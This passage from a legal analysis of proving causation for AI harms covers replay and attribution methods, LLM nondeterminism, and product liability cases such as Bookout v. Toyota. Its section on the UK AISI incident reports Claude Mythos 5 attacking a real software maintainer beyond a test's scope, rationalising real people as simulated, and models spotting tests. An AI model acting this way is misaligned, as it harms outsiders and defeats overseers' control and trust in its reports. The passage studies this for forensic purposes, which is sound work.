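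The reruns also have to resemble the event. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a Mr A, who died after taking a painkiller. In a randomised experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. From these figures, the formula gives a probability of at least 12.5% that the drug caused his death, and the manufacturer argues that its drug has little effect on the death rate. But Mr A chose to take the drug, and among people who made their own choice, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

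Combining the two sets of figures reverses the result. The experiment shows that 1.4% of all patients would die if they did not take the drug. In the second study, 28 of all 2,000 patients, also 1.4%, were non-users who died. These deaths account for everyone who would die without the drug, so nobody who chose to take it would have died without it, and the probability that the drug was necessary for Mr A's death is 100%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but an AI provider could make the manufacturer's argument by testing the corrupted document on thousands of average conversations in which it hardly ever matters. The client should therefore insist on reruns of her own conversation.

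Too few reruns can also make the result look firmer than it is. If the expert did only 100 reruns on each side and counted 12 harmful outputs against 3, the 95% margin of error would put the floor between about 14% and 93%. With 1,000 reruns on each side and the same rates, the range would be about 63% to 83%, all of it above half.

When Tian and Pearl discuss using their bounds to make decisions, they assume that the probabilities reflect our ignorance of fixed facts, such as a patient's genes. They warn that this assumption fails for systems whose randomness is intrinsic. A language model picks its words using random numbers, but these usually come from a program that would produce the same numbers again from the same starting value. If somebody recorded that value, the random numbers in the original run are a fixed fact that an expert can hold constant; otherwise, she can only compare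 rates across repeated runs.

### Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

An agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching, reading, calling other software and checking the results, before it does any harm. An expert can rerun the agent from a chosen step and see whether the outcome changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five ways of intervening, including sampling a step's decision again, forcing a particular action and changing the agent's input. The method uses simulated tools, because rerunning a real payment would pay somebody twice.

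The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several related methods. One of them, CausalFlow, replaces a step in a failed run with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds. These methods mostly measure whether the agent completed its task. In a lawsuit, the expert would have to measure the harm instead, since an agent can complete its task and injure someone in the process.

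Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how easily such a test can pick out the wrong step, using an artificial agent with four steps. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

- An early step tosses a coin and has no effect on the outcome.
- A retrieval step, also a coin toss, is the decisive one.
- A late step tosses a coin and has no effect either.
- An execution step copies the retrieval step with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

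The outcome is a weighted average of the results of the retrieval and execution steps, with equal weights (w = 0.5 on retrieval). In the run under investigation, both steps produced a 1, so the outcome was 1. A step's score is the average outcome after redrawing that step, minus the actual outcome.

| Step | Score with fresh randomness afterwards | Score with the original randomness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
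| Early irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Late irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When reruns use fresh randomness, the irrelevant early step gets the same score as the decisive one. Rerunning the agent from the early step also repeats the random retrieval, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5 even though the early step contributed nothing. The late step's score is raised in a similar way, because execution comes after it. Mahale proves that the two pairs of scores are equal on every possible run of this agent, so more reruns would not help.

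The remedy is to reuse the original run's random numbers for every later step. The early step can then change without affecting anything else, so it scores zero. This is also closer to the but-for test, which concerns this event with one thing changed, not how a fresh attempt would turn out.

The remedy can wrongly give the decisive step a score of zero. On about one run in ten, the random draw makes the execution step do the opposite of the retrieval step. If retrieval produced a 1, execution produced a 0 and the outcome was 0.5. If retrieval had produced a 0, the same draw would have made execution produce a 1, and the outcome would still have been 0.5. The two effects cancel, so retrieval scores zero, like the irrelevant steps. Yet if the expert holds the execution step at what it actually did and redraws only the retrieval step, the outcome shifts by 0.25 on average.

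A score of zero therefore does not rule out a step as a cause, much as the but-for test fails to identify either robot as a cause when two shatter a window together. In this example, the cancellation is exact only because the two weights are equal. Mahale kept them equal as the worst case for the method. At other weights, the score was never exactly zero.

This test can miss the effect of a fixed rule. If a step always gives the same result, redrawing it changes nothing, so it scores zero however important it was. The robot's 50% braking threshold would score zero for this reason. To measure its effect, the expert has to set a different value, as the pedestrian's expert did.

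Experts can also disagree because their methods measure different things. Shah's method looks for the last step at which the outcome was still open, while Mahale's measure looks for the step whose choice made the difference. Over 60 runs of the four-step agent, Shah's method identified the execution step every time, and Mahale's measure identified the retrieval step in 52. If one company supplied the search tool and another the payment tool, the choice of method could decide which of them looks responsible, so each expert should have to state what their method measures.

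No one should convert these scores into shares of blame, because direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a loan but also cause a later check to raise a flag. In a variant of the four-step example where this happens, the indirect effect is 133% of the total effect.

All of this is mathematics and simulation on a toy agent. Mahale planned to test on a live system whether the data that monitoring tools record, such as a step's duration or the length of its output, can identify the steps that caused a decision. The test was not run because no suitable system was available. The four-step example is not evidence of how often these errors occur in real agents.

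### Why an exact replay usually fails

A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Asking the same question repeatedly often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

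Rerunning a model on the same input can produce a different output because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracts the hundred billion billion, it gets 0 because the 0.1 was lost in rounding, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group changes the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference that results can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

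Kim is right that a trained model will repeat its output if someone reproduces all the relevant conditions, but those conditions include how busy the server was at the time. A user's transcript does not show this, and the provider may not have recorded it.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the calculations independent of the group size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

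To rerun the event, an expert has to use the same hardware and software versions as the original. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measured how outputs diverge when these change, and found that the numerical precision of the calculations is critical. It proposes storing the model in a compact format but calculating with more digits, which reduces the divergence and uses less memory than storing the model with more digits too.

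Holding the randomness fixed is harder still once the expert has changed something. A model chooses a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and picking the token assigned to the part of that range where the number falls. If the change shifts those parts, the same number can select a different token. In a simulation with 32 possible tokens and a modest shift, Mahale found that reusing the number gave the same token 41% of the time. A more careful method, which compares the old and new probabilities before each choice, gave the same token 82% of the time. This method needs the original probabilities, so the expert must have a record of them or recompute them with the model.

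Replay can still be useful, but these limitations change what a fair test requires. The expert should first rerun the original event many times, unchanged, to measure how much the output varies. Mahale would not let anyone report an effect smaller than that background variation.

A defendant who reruns the conversation once and gets harmless advice has proved very little. If the system gives harmful advice 12% of the time, a single rerun will be harmless 88% of the time, and ten reruns will all be harmless about 28% of the time. A claimant who reproduces the harmful advice once has shown that the system can give it, but not why it did.

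### The UK investigation of Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of several AI models when some of them acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counts 122 runs, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of those 10 to its model Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. The model stayed within bounds in about four out of five runs, so a single clean rerun would have been misleading here too.

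In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. The model's written reasoning had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. Mistaking real people for simulated ones appears to fully explain the attack. If it does, the model should have stopped once it had the correct information.

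Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replay. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, which the model then continues from. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the test and outside its scope. They then ran the model from the edited summary with simulated tools and no internet access, 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

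With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

We can apply Tian and Pearl's bounds to these counts. The attack continued in every run after the researchers supplied the missing information, so p₀ is 100%, the ceiling is zero, and the missing information was not a but-for cause of the attack continuing. For the missing prohibition, p₁ is 100% and p₀ is 12%, so the floor and the ceiling are both 88%. These figures are rough because each condition had only 25 runs. The 88% could easily be anything from 70% to 96%, and a small effect of the missing information could have gone undetected.

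The replay also began late, after the model had already taken steps against the maintainer, and the summary listed further steps the model planned to take. The experiment shows that correct information did not stop an attack in progress, but it doesn't show whether that information would have prevented one from starting.

A second experiment tested whether the behaviour was specific to this incident by putting eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 in 1%. The first and last figures may not be enough to show that Mythos 5's particular training was necessary for its attacks, even though putting them into the formula would make that seem almost certain.

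That would assume that nothing else differed, but newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that they were in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. Similarly, they left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident replay because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Replaying an incident with a capable model requires a convincing simulation, because a model that detects the simulation may behave differently from the one that caused the harm.

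The investigators held the complete transcripts, could read the models' full reasoning and worked closely with Anthropic. Few claimants will have these advantages. AISI and Anthropic both had a stake in the findings, since AISI had run the test that went wrong and Anthropic had built the model. Anthropic published its own analysis, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

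Replay was also unnecessary for establishing one of the most important causes, which was internet access. AISI had deliberately given the models this access, as was then its standard practice, and Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without it. The experiment can show that the model's conduct and the missing prohibition were also but-for causes, but a court would still have to decide which people had a duty to act differently.

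### Explanations as evidence

A system's own explanation of why it acted may be worth little, and the UK replay is the best evidence of this so far. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, researchers asked Mythos 5 separately about the attack, and more often than not it answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked just as often as before. Five other models also frequently attacked in cases where they said an attack would harm real people, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions nearly vanished when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

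The model often gave bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of invalid argument that models used to argue that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, though that was the correct year. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

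As the attack went on, the model also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though the evidence it was gathering mostly suggested otherwise. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. They concede that their evidence for this is indirect.

These results come from cybersecurity exercises and do not show that models' explanations are always wrong. The researchers say they could not have understood the incident without reading the model's reasoning. A court can use such reasoning to identify possible causes to test in the next replay. The reasoning may also show what a company could have noticed if it had been monitoring the model. But when an agent logs an innocent reason for a transfer, the log does not prove that the reason produced the transfer, and a defendant should not be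 held to an agent's "confession" either.

A feature-attribution chart shows how much each input, such as income or postcode, raised or lowered a model's score compared with some baseline, but not whether that input changed the decision. Suppose a lender's system requires 50 points and gives an applicant 30. The chart shows that her postcode lowered her score by 10 points, more than any other input did. Without that reduction she would have had 40 points and the lender would still have refused her, so her postcode was not a but-for cause of the refusal. For an applicant with 49 points, an input that lowered the score by only 2 points could be one.

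The chart also depends on choices the analyst makes, including the baseline and how to divide credit between inputs that are correlated, as income and postcode often are. How much these choices matter in practice is uncertain, but there is cause for concern from a related technique, which tries to explain a model through its internal components. Mahale cites a companion study of that technique in which the conclusion flipped for 73.2% of pairs of analyses that made different but defensible choices.

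Grozdanovski's *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* argues that a fair trial requires explanations of why a system produced the harmful output, and that EU law mainly helps the parties check whether the defendant complied with technical standards. The refused applicant needs to know more than whether the lender complied, but an explanation helps her prove causation only if somebody can test it. A simple test here is to change only the postcode in her application and see whether the lender's system still refuses her.

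## Proving a defect without seeing inside the system

Sometimes a claimant cannot rerun the system because the provider has retired the model or nobody recorded the inputs. The claimant then has to prove link 2 by inference. American courts allowed this long before AI. For example, if the steering of a new car fails on the way home from the dealer, a jury can find the car defective without knowing which part broke. Product liability is mostly state law, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

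### Whether AI software is a product

Product liability covers products, not services. A delivery robot is clearly a product, but a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers may not be. If a court classes the chatbot as a service, an injured user will usually have to prove that somebody was careless.

The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with a chatbot on the Character A.I. app. The company argued that the app was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* reports that the company also argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

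On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. As Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains, she held that the app is a product so long as the alleged defect lies in its design rather than in ideas or expressions within it. The two are hard to separate in a chatbot, because users experience its design almost entirely through words. A missing age check clearly counts as design and an opinion the chatbot expressed clearly counts as expression, but a tendency to agree with whatever the user says could count as either.

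Courts will have to decide that question soon. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in which claimants allege, among other things, that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service".

*Garcia* does not bind the California court, and it came at a stage when the judge had to assume that the alleged facts were true. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence of any corrective measures by the defendants, which might have changed the result later. The judge also did not decide whether a suicide breaks the chain at link 4, which a later section discusses.

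Congress could settle for the whole country whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would make them "covered products". Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that individuals and attorneys general could sue in federal court within four years, even over harm that occurred before the law passed. The act would override state law only where the two conflict. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill tracker, listed no further action by mid-June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

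### Manufacturing defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's intended design, however careful the maker was. Claimants usually prove this by comparing the product with other units, such as a cracked bottle with sound ones. This rarely works for software, because every copy is normally identical. It can work if something went wrong between the approved design and the delivered system. For example, a robot's camera may be mounted at the wrong angle, or its copy of the model may be corrupted. An investigator could detect the corruption by comparing the copy's hash with the original's.

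The intended design of a learned model is also unclear. Engineers choose the data, the structure and the training goal, but nobody specifies the resulting behaviour. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the claimant can argue that the provider never intended to train on the poisoned data. If the model learned the wrong pattern from the intended data, every copy has the same flaw, and a court would probably treat that as a question of design.

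### Design defects

States use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. This test suits a claimant who cannot see inside the system, because jurors know without expert testimony that a delivery robot should not drive into someone standing in plain view.

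The test fails where ordinary people have no basis for an expectation. California's Supreme Court set this limit in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the ankle-injury case from the first section, because drivers don't know how a car's metal parts should behave in a particular collision. Jurors are also unlikely to know how many tumours a good image-reading system should miss.

The other test weighs the design's risks against its usefulness. The Restatement requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The jury can then apply the but-for test by asking whether the same accident would have happened with the alternative design. The alternative must also have been feasible when the product was sold and must not create equally serious dangers elsewhere.

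The pedestrian has an unusually good alternative in the 30% braking threshold, because the manufacturer had used it until a month before. She still has to answer the objection that such a sensitive robot would brake for shadows. A claimant who can't cite an earlier setting may instead point to a newer model that handles the same situation well, but AI improves so quickly that this may prove only what was possible a year after the sale.

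A claimant can propose a safeguard outside the model instead of a better set of weights. The client of the financial advice firm, for example, could propose a separate check that blocks recommendations of unregistered products. An expert could test that check on her conversation and on thousands of others. Some developers argue that this analysis doesn't fit language models because, as the National Law Review article notes, nobody can trace an output to a specific piece of programming, but testing the check doesn't require tracing the output. Retraining the model is a much weaker proposal because it changes behaviour everywhere. A retrained model might do better on average and still have given her the same advice.

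Pointing to a cheap, well-known alternative design does not prove a defect if that design would have made no difference to the accident. In October 2013 a Los Angeles jury cleared Toyota of liability for a driver's death in a 2006 Camry. The claimants had argued that Toyota should have fitted a system that lets the brake override the accelerator. *Jury Finds Toyota Not Liable in Camry Driver's Death* (2013) quotes Toyota as saying the jury found that the car's design did not contribute to the accident.

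*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) identifies the hardest cases as those in which a medical AI system causes an injury through reasoning nobody can interpret, while working as designed and complying with safety regulations. Such a system has no manufacturing defect. If no competing system performs better, the injured person may also have no alternative design to point to.

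### Missing warnings

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. This helps a claimant without access to the model, because she need not explain why the system fails. She has to show that the maker knew or should have known that it sometimes fails, and internal test results may be enough.

Causation then depends on whether a warning would have changed anyone's behaviour. Many states presume that the user would have read and heeded an adequate warning, which helps plaintiffs most when the user is dead and cannot testify. California courts have not adopted this presumption. Where it applies, the defendant can rebut it by showing that the user already knew of the risk or habitually ignored warnings. A defendant would use evidence like the driver's 23 strikeouts in *Benavides*.

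Many AI products carry a notice that they can make mistakes. A claimant can argue that such a notice is too general to be adequate, since it would not warn a driver that the car may fail to brake for a parked vehicle. The pedestrian never read the robot's manual, so she would have to show that a warning about poor detection at dusk would have led the supermarket to keep the robot indoors in the evening.

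### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Section 3 of the Restatement, often called the malfunction doctrine, comes closest to letting a plaintiff prove a defect without seeing inside the system. A court may infer that a defect existing at the time of sale caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect. For the court to draw this inference, the incident must be of a kind that product defects ordinarily cause, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes.

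Whether a type of accident "ordinarily" results from a defect depends on how often sound products fail in the same way. Suppose that 1% of delivery robots have a serious defect, and that these hit a clearly visible pedestrian once in every 1,000 encounters, while sound robots do so once in a million. In 100 million encounters, the defective robots would cause about 1,000 collisions and the sound ones 99. A collision would be about 91% likely to involve a defective robot, so the inference of a defect would be strong. If sound robots had such collisions 20 times in a million encounters, they would cause 1,980, and the probability would fall to about 34%.

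The doctrine suits gross failures better than errors that everyone expects. An image-reading system that misses 5% of tumours will miss some even if it is the best available, so one missed tumour is poor evidence of a defect. The inference of a defect is also weaker if a pedestrian may have stepped out suddenly or someone may have tampered with a robot. And because the defect must have existed at the time of sale, a manufacturer may argue that a later update introduced it, although that is a poor defence if the manufacturer wrote the update.

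A federal judge in California, James Selna, applied similar reasoning to software in October 2013. Ida Starr St. John had testified that her 2005 Toyota Camry sped up when she took her foot off the brake, and that the brakes then failed to stop it. Toyota argued that the claimant had to identify a specific defect. Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013) reports Selna's ruling that, under Georgia law, circumstantial evidence may be enough if it shows a malfunction and the product cannot record its own failures. He allowed the claims over design and warnings to go to a jury. The ruling therefore reduces the advantage a company can gain by never keeping a log.

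*Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") is the equivalent rule for negligence. It dates from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The jury may infer carelessness if that kind of accident does not ordinarily happen without it. The traditional version also requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm.

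A provider that runs a model on its own servers and can change it at any time has more control over it than a manufacturer has over a toaster it has sold. But where several companies each control part of the system, the claimant may not be able to show which one was probably careless. Res ipsa loquitur also requires evidence of carelessness, while the malfunction doctrine requires only evidence of a defect. A careful developer can still produce a model with a dangerous flaw. Jurors know that barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone was careless, but they have no comparable experience of how careful developers' models fail.

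### Bookout v. Toyota: a fault that left no trace

*Bookout v. Toyota* is the leading example of a jury blaming software for a death without direct evidence that the software failed. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, it accelerated and the brakes would not stop it. She pulled the parking brake. The right rear tyre made a 150-foot skid mark and the left rear tyre a 25-foot one, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy sympathetic to the claimants. The car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout spent five months recovering.

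The NZ Herald reported that Toyota's lawyer suggested Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. Juries had accepted Toyota's defence in every earlier injury trial that reached a verdict.

The best independent evidence also favoured Toyota. The Camry model in *Bookout* used sensors, a computer and a motor, instead of a mechanical link, to connect the accelerator to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had asked NASA engineers to find out whether these electronics could cause unintended acceleration. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reports that they examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained.

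The team found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings in the complaints, and did not consider them a likely cause. Complaints had not risen when Toyota introduced the system across its models, though they rose with publicity. But the engineers wrote that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". They described how a software malfunction in the main processor could open the throttle without the monitoring system detecting it and without leaving an error code.

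Michael Barr, an expert for the claimants, told the jury that he had found such a malfunction. He and three other engineers had studied Toyota's source code for about 18 months in a secure room. His slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe a computer running 24 programs, or tasks. The one he called Task X calculated how far to open the throttle, and most of the failsafes depended on it. Barr's explanation had four steps:

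1. A software bug or hardware fault changed a single bit in the memory that recorded which tasks were running. Toyota had not protected this bit with a second copy, and the memory had no error correction.
2. Task X stopped. Another task held the throttle open at the last calculated angle, or at a corrupted one, and the accelerator pedal no longer had any effect.
3. The failsafes inside Task X stopped with it. A "watchdog", whose job is to restart a computer that has stopped working properly, could not detect the loss of most tasks.
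4. A second chip would have cut the throttle if the driver had pressed the brake after Task X stopped. But if her foot was already on the brake, even lightly, the chip would act only once she lifted it completely.

In tests, engineers deliberately stopped Task X. One car set to cruise at 68 mph went past 90 mph, and no failsafe acted for 30 seconds. This is strong evidence of general causation, because it shows that losing one task could make a Camry accelerate. But nobody could show that Task X had stopped in Bookout's car, because Toyota's software did not log such errors and restarting the engine removed any sign of them.

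Barr therefore argued by elimination. Photographs gave no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspections found no mechanical problem. Schwarz had described the driver as alert and braking. Another expert calculated that the car would have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed. Barr accepted that he could not identify the software defect with complete certainty, but considered the loss of Task X more likely than not.

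On 24 October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which made punitive damages possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013) reports that Toyota settled before sunrise the next day. As a result, no appeal court reviewed the evidence, and the verdict does not bind other courts. It still had a considerable practical effect, as Toyota went on to settle more than 250 death and injury cases, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*.

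### Whether the jury got it right

The claimants' lawyer, Graham Esdale, thought the skid marks had done much to win the case. The marks prove that Bookout tried to stop, but not which pedal she pressed first. The stopping-distance calculation matters more because if she had hit the wrong pedal and then corrected herself, the throttle would have closed when she let go of the accelerator, and the car should have stopped sooner.

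The weakest part of Barr's theory is the fourth step. It requires that Bookout's foot was on the brake when Task X stopped and never came fully off it afterwards, although she was supposedly pumping the pedal. Barr answered that many drivers who pump the brakes do not release them completely. That makes the sequence possible, but the jury could not know how probable it was. An argument by elimination can mislead if the remaining explanation is very unlikely, or if nobody has thought of the right one.

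In its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016), NHTSA rejected a request for a recall and stated that no one, including the experts who had testified, had identified a "specific and reproducible" mechanism that produces unintended acceleration. Barr's team could reproduce what happened after Task X stopped, but not a sequence in ordinary driving that made it stop. A regulator deciding whether to recall millions of cars can reasonably ask for a reproducible mechanism, while a jury in a civil case has to decide only which account of one crash is more likely.

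David Cummings, an engineer whose company later worked for several car manufacturers, considers the verdict wrong. In *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (2017), he also objects to how the claimants attacked the general quality of Toyota's code. Philip Koopman, their other software expert, had testified that Toyota used about 10,000 global variables (values that any part of a program can change), when the academic standard was zero. Koopman had not seen the code himself. Cummings examined 8,552 lines of code from one of Koopman's own academic projects and counted at least 68 global variables. At that rate, a program the size of Toyota's, about a million lines, would have nearly 8,000.

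This weakens the claim that the number of variables alone proves bad engineering. The number has no bearing on Koopman's other main criticism, that a single fault could defeat Toyota's safety system. Neither criticism proves what happened in the 2007 crash. Poor code can support a finding of defect and make a malfunction more plausible, but the claimant still has to connect the code to the crash.

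Barr also said that NASA had worked from wrong information. According to his slides, NASA's engineers believed that the main processor's memory had error correction, and that one critical area of memory was at most 41% full when it could reach 94%. If he is right, NASA's failure to find a fault is weaker evidence that there was none, but it is still not evidence that a fault occurred.

A recorded trace might not have settled the matter either. The crash recorder in the 2016 case seemed to show that the driver had pressed the brake and the accelerator at the same time, which her husband took as evidence of faulty software. NHTSA explained that the brake reading updated immediately, while the accelerator reading could be half a second old. Data from another control unit showed that she had never pressed both pedals together.

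### How courts screen experts

A claimant who relies on inference usually needs an expert to explain why the inference is sound, and the judge may exclude that testimony before the jury hears it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that the testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A 2023 amendment made it explicit that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury.

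In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging whether a method is reliable. They include whether anyone has tested it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. The Court later extended this approach to engineers' testimony.

In *St. John*, Judge Selna excluded a software expert's testimony about a particular "full-throttle bug" because the theory was testable and nobody had tested it. He admitted other testimony about coding practices and alternative designs. A claimant may therefore get to trial without naming the exact bug, but an expert who does name one should have tested the theory.

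An AI forensic expert could meet some of these demands. If she has rerun the client's conversation with and without the corrupted document, she can report the margins of error, and the defendant's expert can repeat the test. The two experts' outputs can differ in wording as long as their rates of harmful advice match.

A claimant's case is much weaker if it relies on a tool meant to identify the decisive step in an agent's run. There is no accepted standard for such tools, and two of them can identify different steps in the same run. An expert could measure a tool's error rate by planting a known fault in each of a series of test systems and counting how often the tool finds it. Even if the tool found all 60 faults in 60 systems, its true error rate could be as high as about 5%, and it might be higher on a system unlike those tested. The same demands apply to a defence expert who uses such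 a tool to blame the user.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI tool. Its role is less clear when a party offers the tool's output without an expert, for example through a technician who only ran the software and printed a crash reconstruction. In August 2025 the federal rules committees published a draft Rule 707 that would subject such "machine-generated evidence" to the same reliability requirements.

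Groups on both sides of product liability disputes said the draft rule was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla in *Benavides*, observed that an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, also called the rule overly broad.

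In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to send the rule forward and prepared a new version that covers only artificial intelligence. According to Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, a party offering an AI system's output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, and some commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests. The other side would also be entitled to reasonable notice.

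The new version could affect the evidence from the accident itself. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot transcript offered only to prove what the chatbot wrote. But if the pedestrian offers the robot's detection log to prove where she was standing, she is relying on an AI system's judgment about the world, so she might need an expert to vouch for it. The manufacturer would face the same requirement if it used the log to prove that she stepped out suddenly, but it employs people who can explain the system.

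Rule 707 is not in force. The committee scheduled a conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. For now, a party who wants to keep unexplained AI output out of federal court has to rely on the existing rules, for example by arguing that Rule 702 already covers it.

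## Rules that move the burden of proof

A claimant who preserves the evidence, obtains disclosure and hires good experts may still be unable to prove why an AI system failed. She then normally loses, because she carries the burden of proof. Some rules change that result by requiring the court to accept a fact unless the defendant disproves it (a rebuttable presumption), letting the claimant succeed on weaker evidence than usual, or making the defendant prove a point from the outset. The European Union's new product liability directive combines all three, and it covers AI software as well as machines.

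### Where Article 10 starts

The main rules are in Article 10. Its first paragraph leaves the burden with the claimant, who must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The later paragraphs require the court to presume the defect or the causal link in certain situations.

Suppose that a German supermarket bought the delivery robot new in 2027, the robot breaks the pedestrian's wrist, and she sues the manufacturer. Her X-ray proves the damage. Without any presumption, she would have to overcome the judge's reasonable doubts about whether the 50% braking threshold was a defect and whether the robot would have stopped in time with a lower one.

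### Presuming a defect

If the manufacturer defies an order to disclose the robot's detection log, the court must presume a defect, so the pedestrian no longer has to prove that the threshold was too high.

The manufacturer's best reply, that no such log exists, may not be enough. The explanatory notes to Germany's implementing bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), state that a defendant may have to create a document by compiling data it already holds. A manufacturer with raw sensor data could therefore not refuse merely because nobody had turned the data into a readable list of detected objects. But this presumption covers only the defect, so if the manufacturer withholds a recording of how suddenly the pedestrian stepped out, she still needs another way to prove causation.

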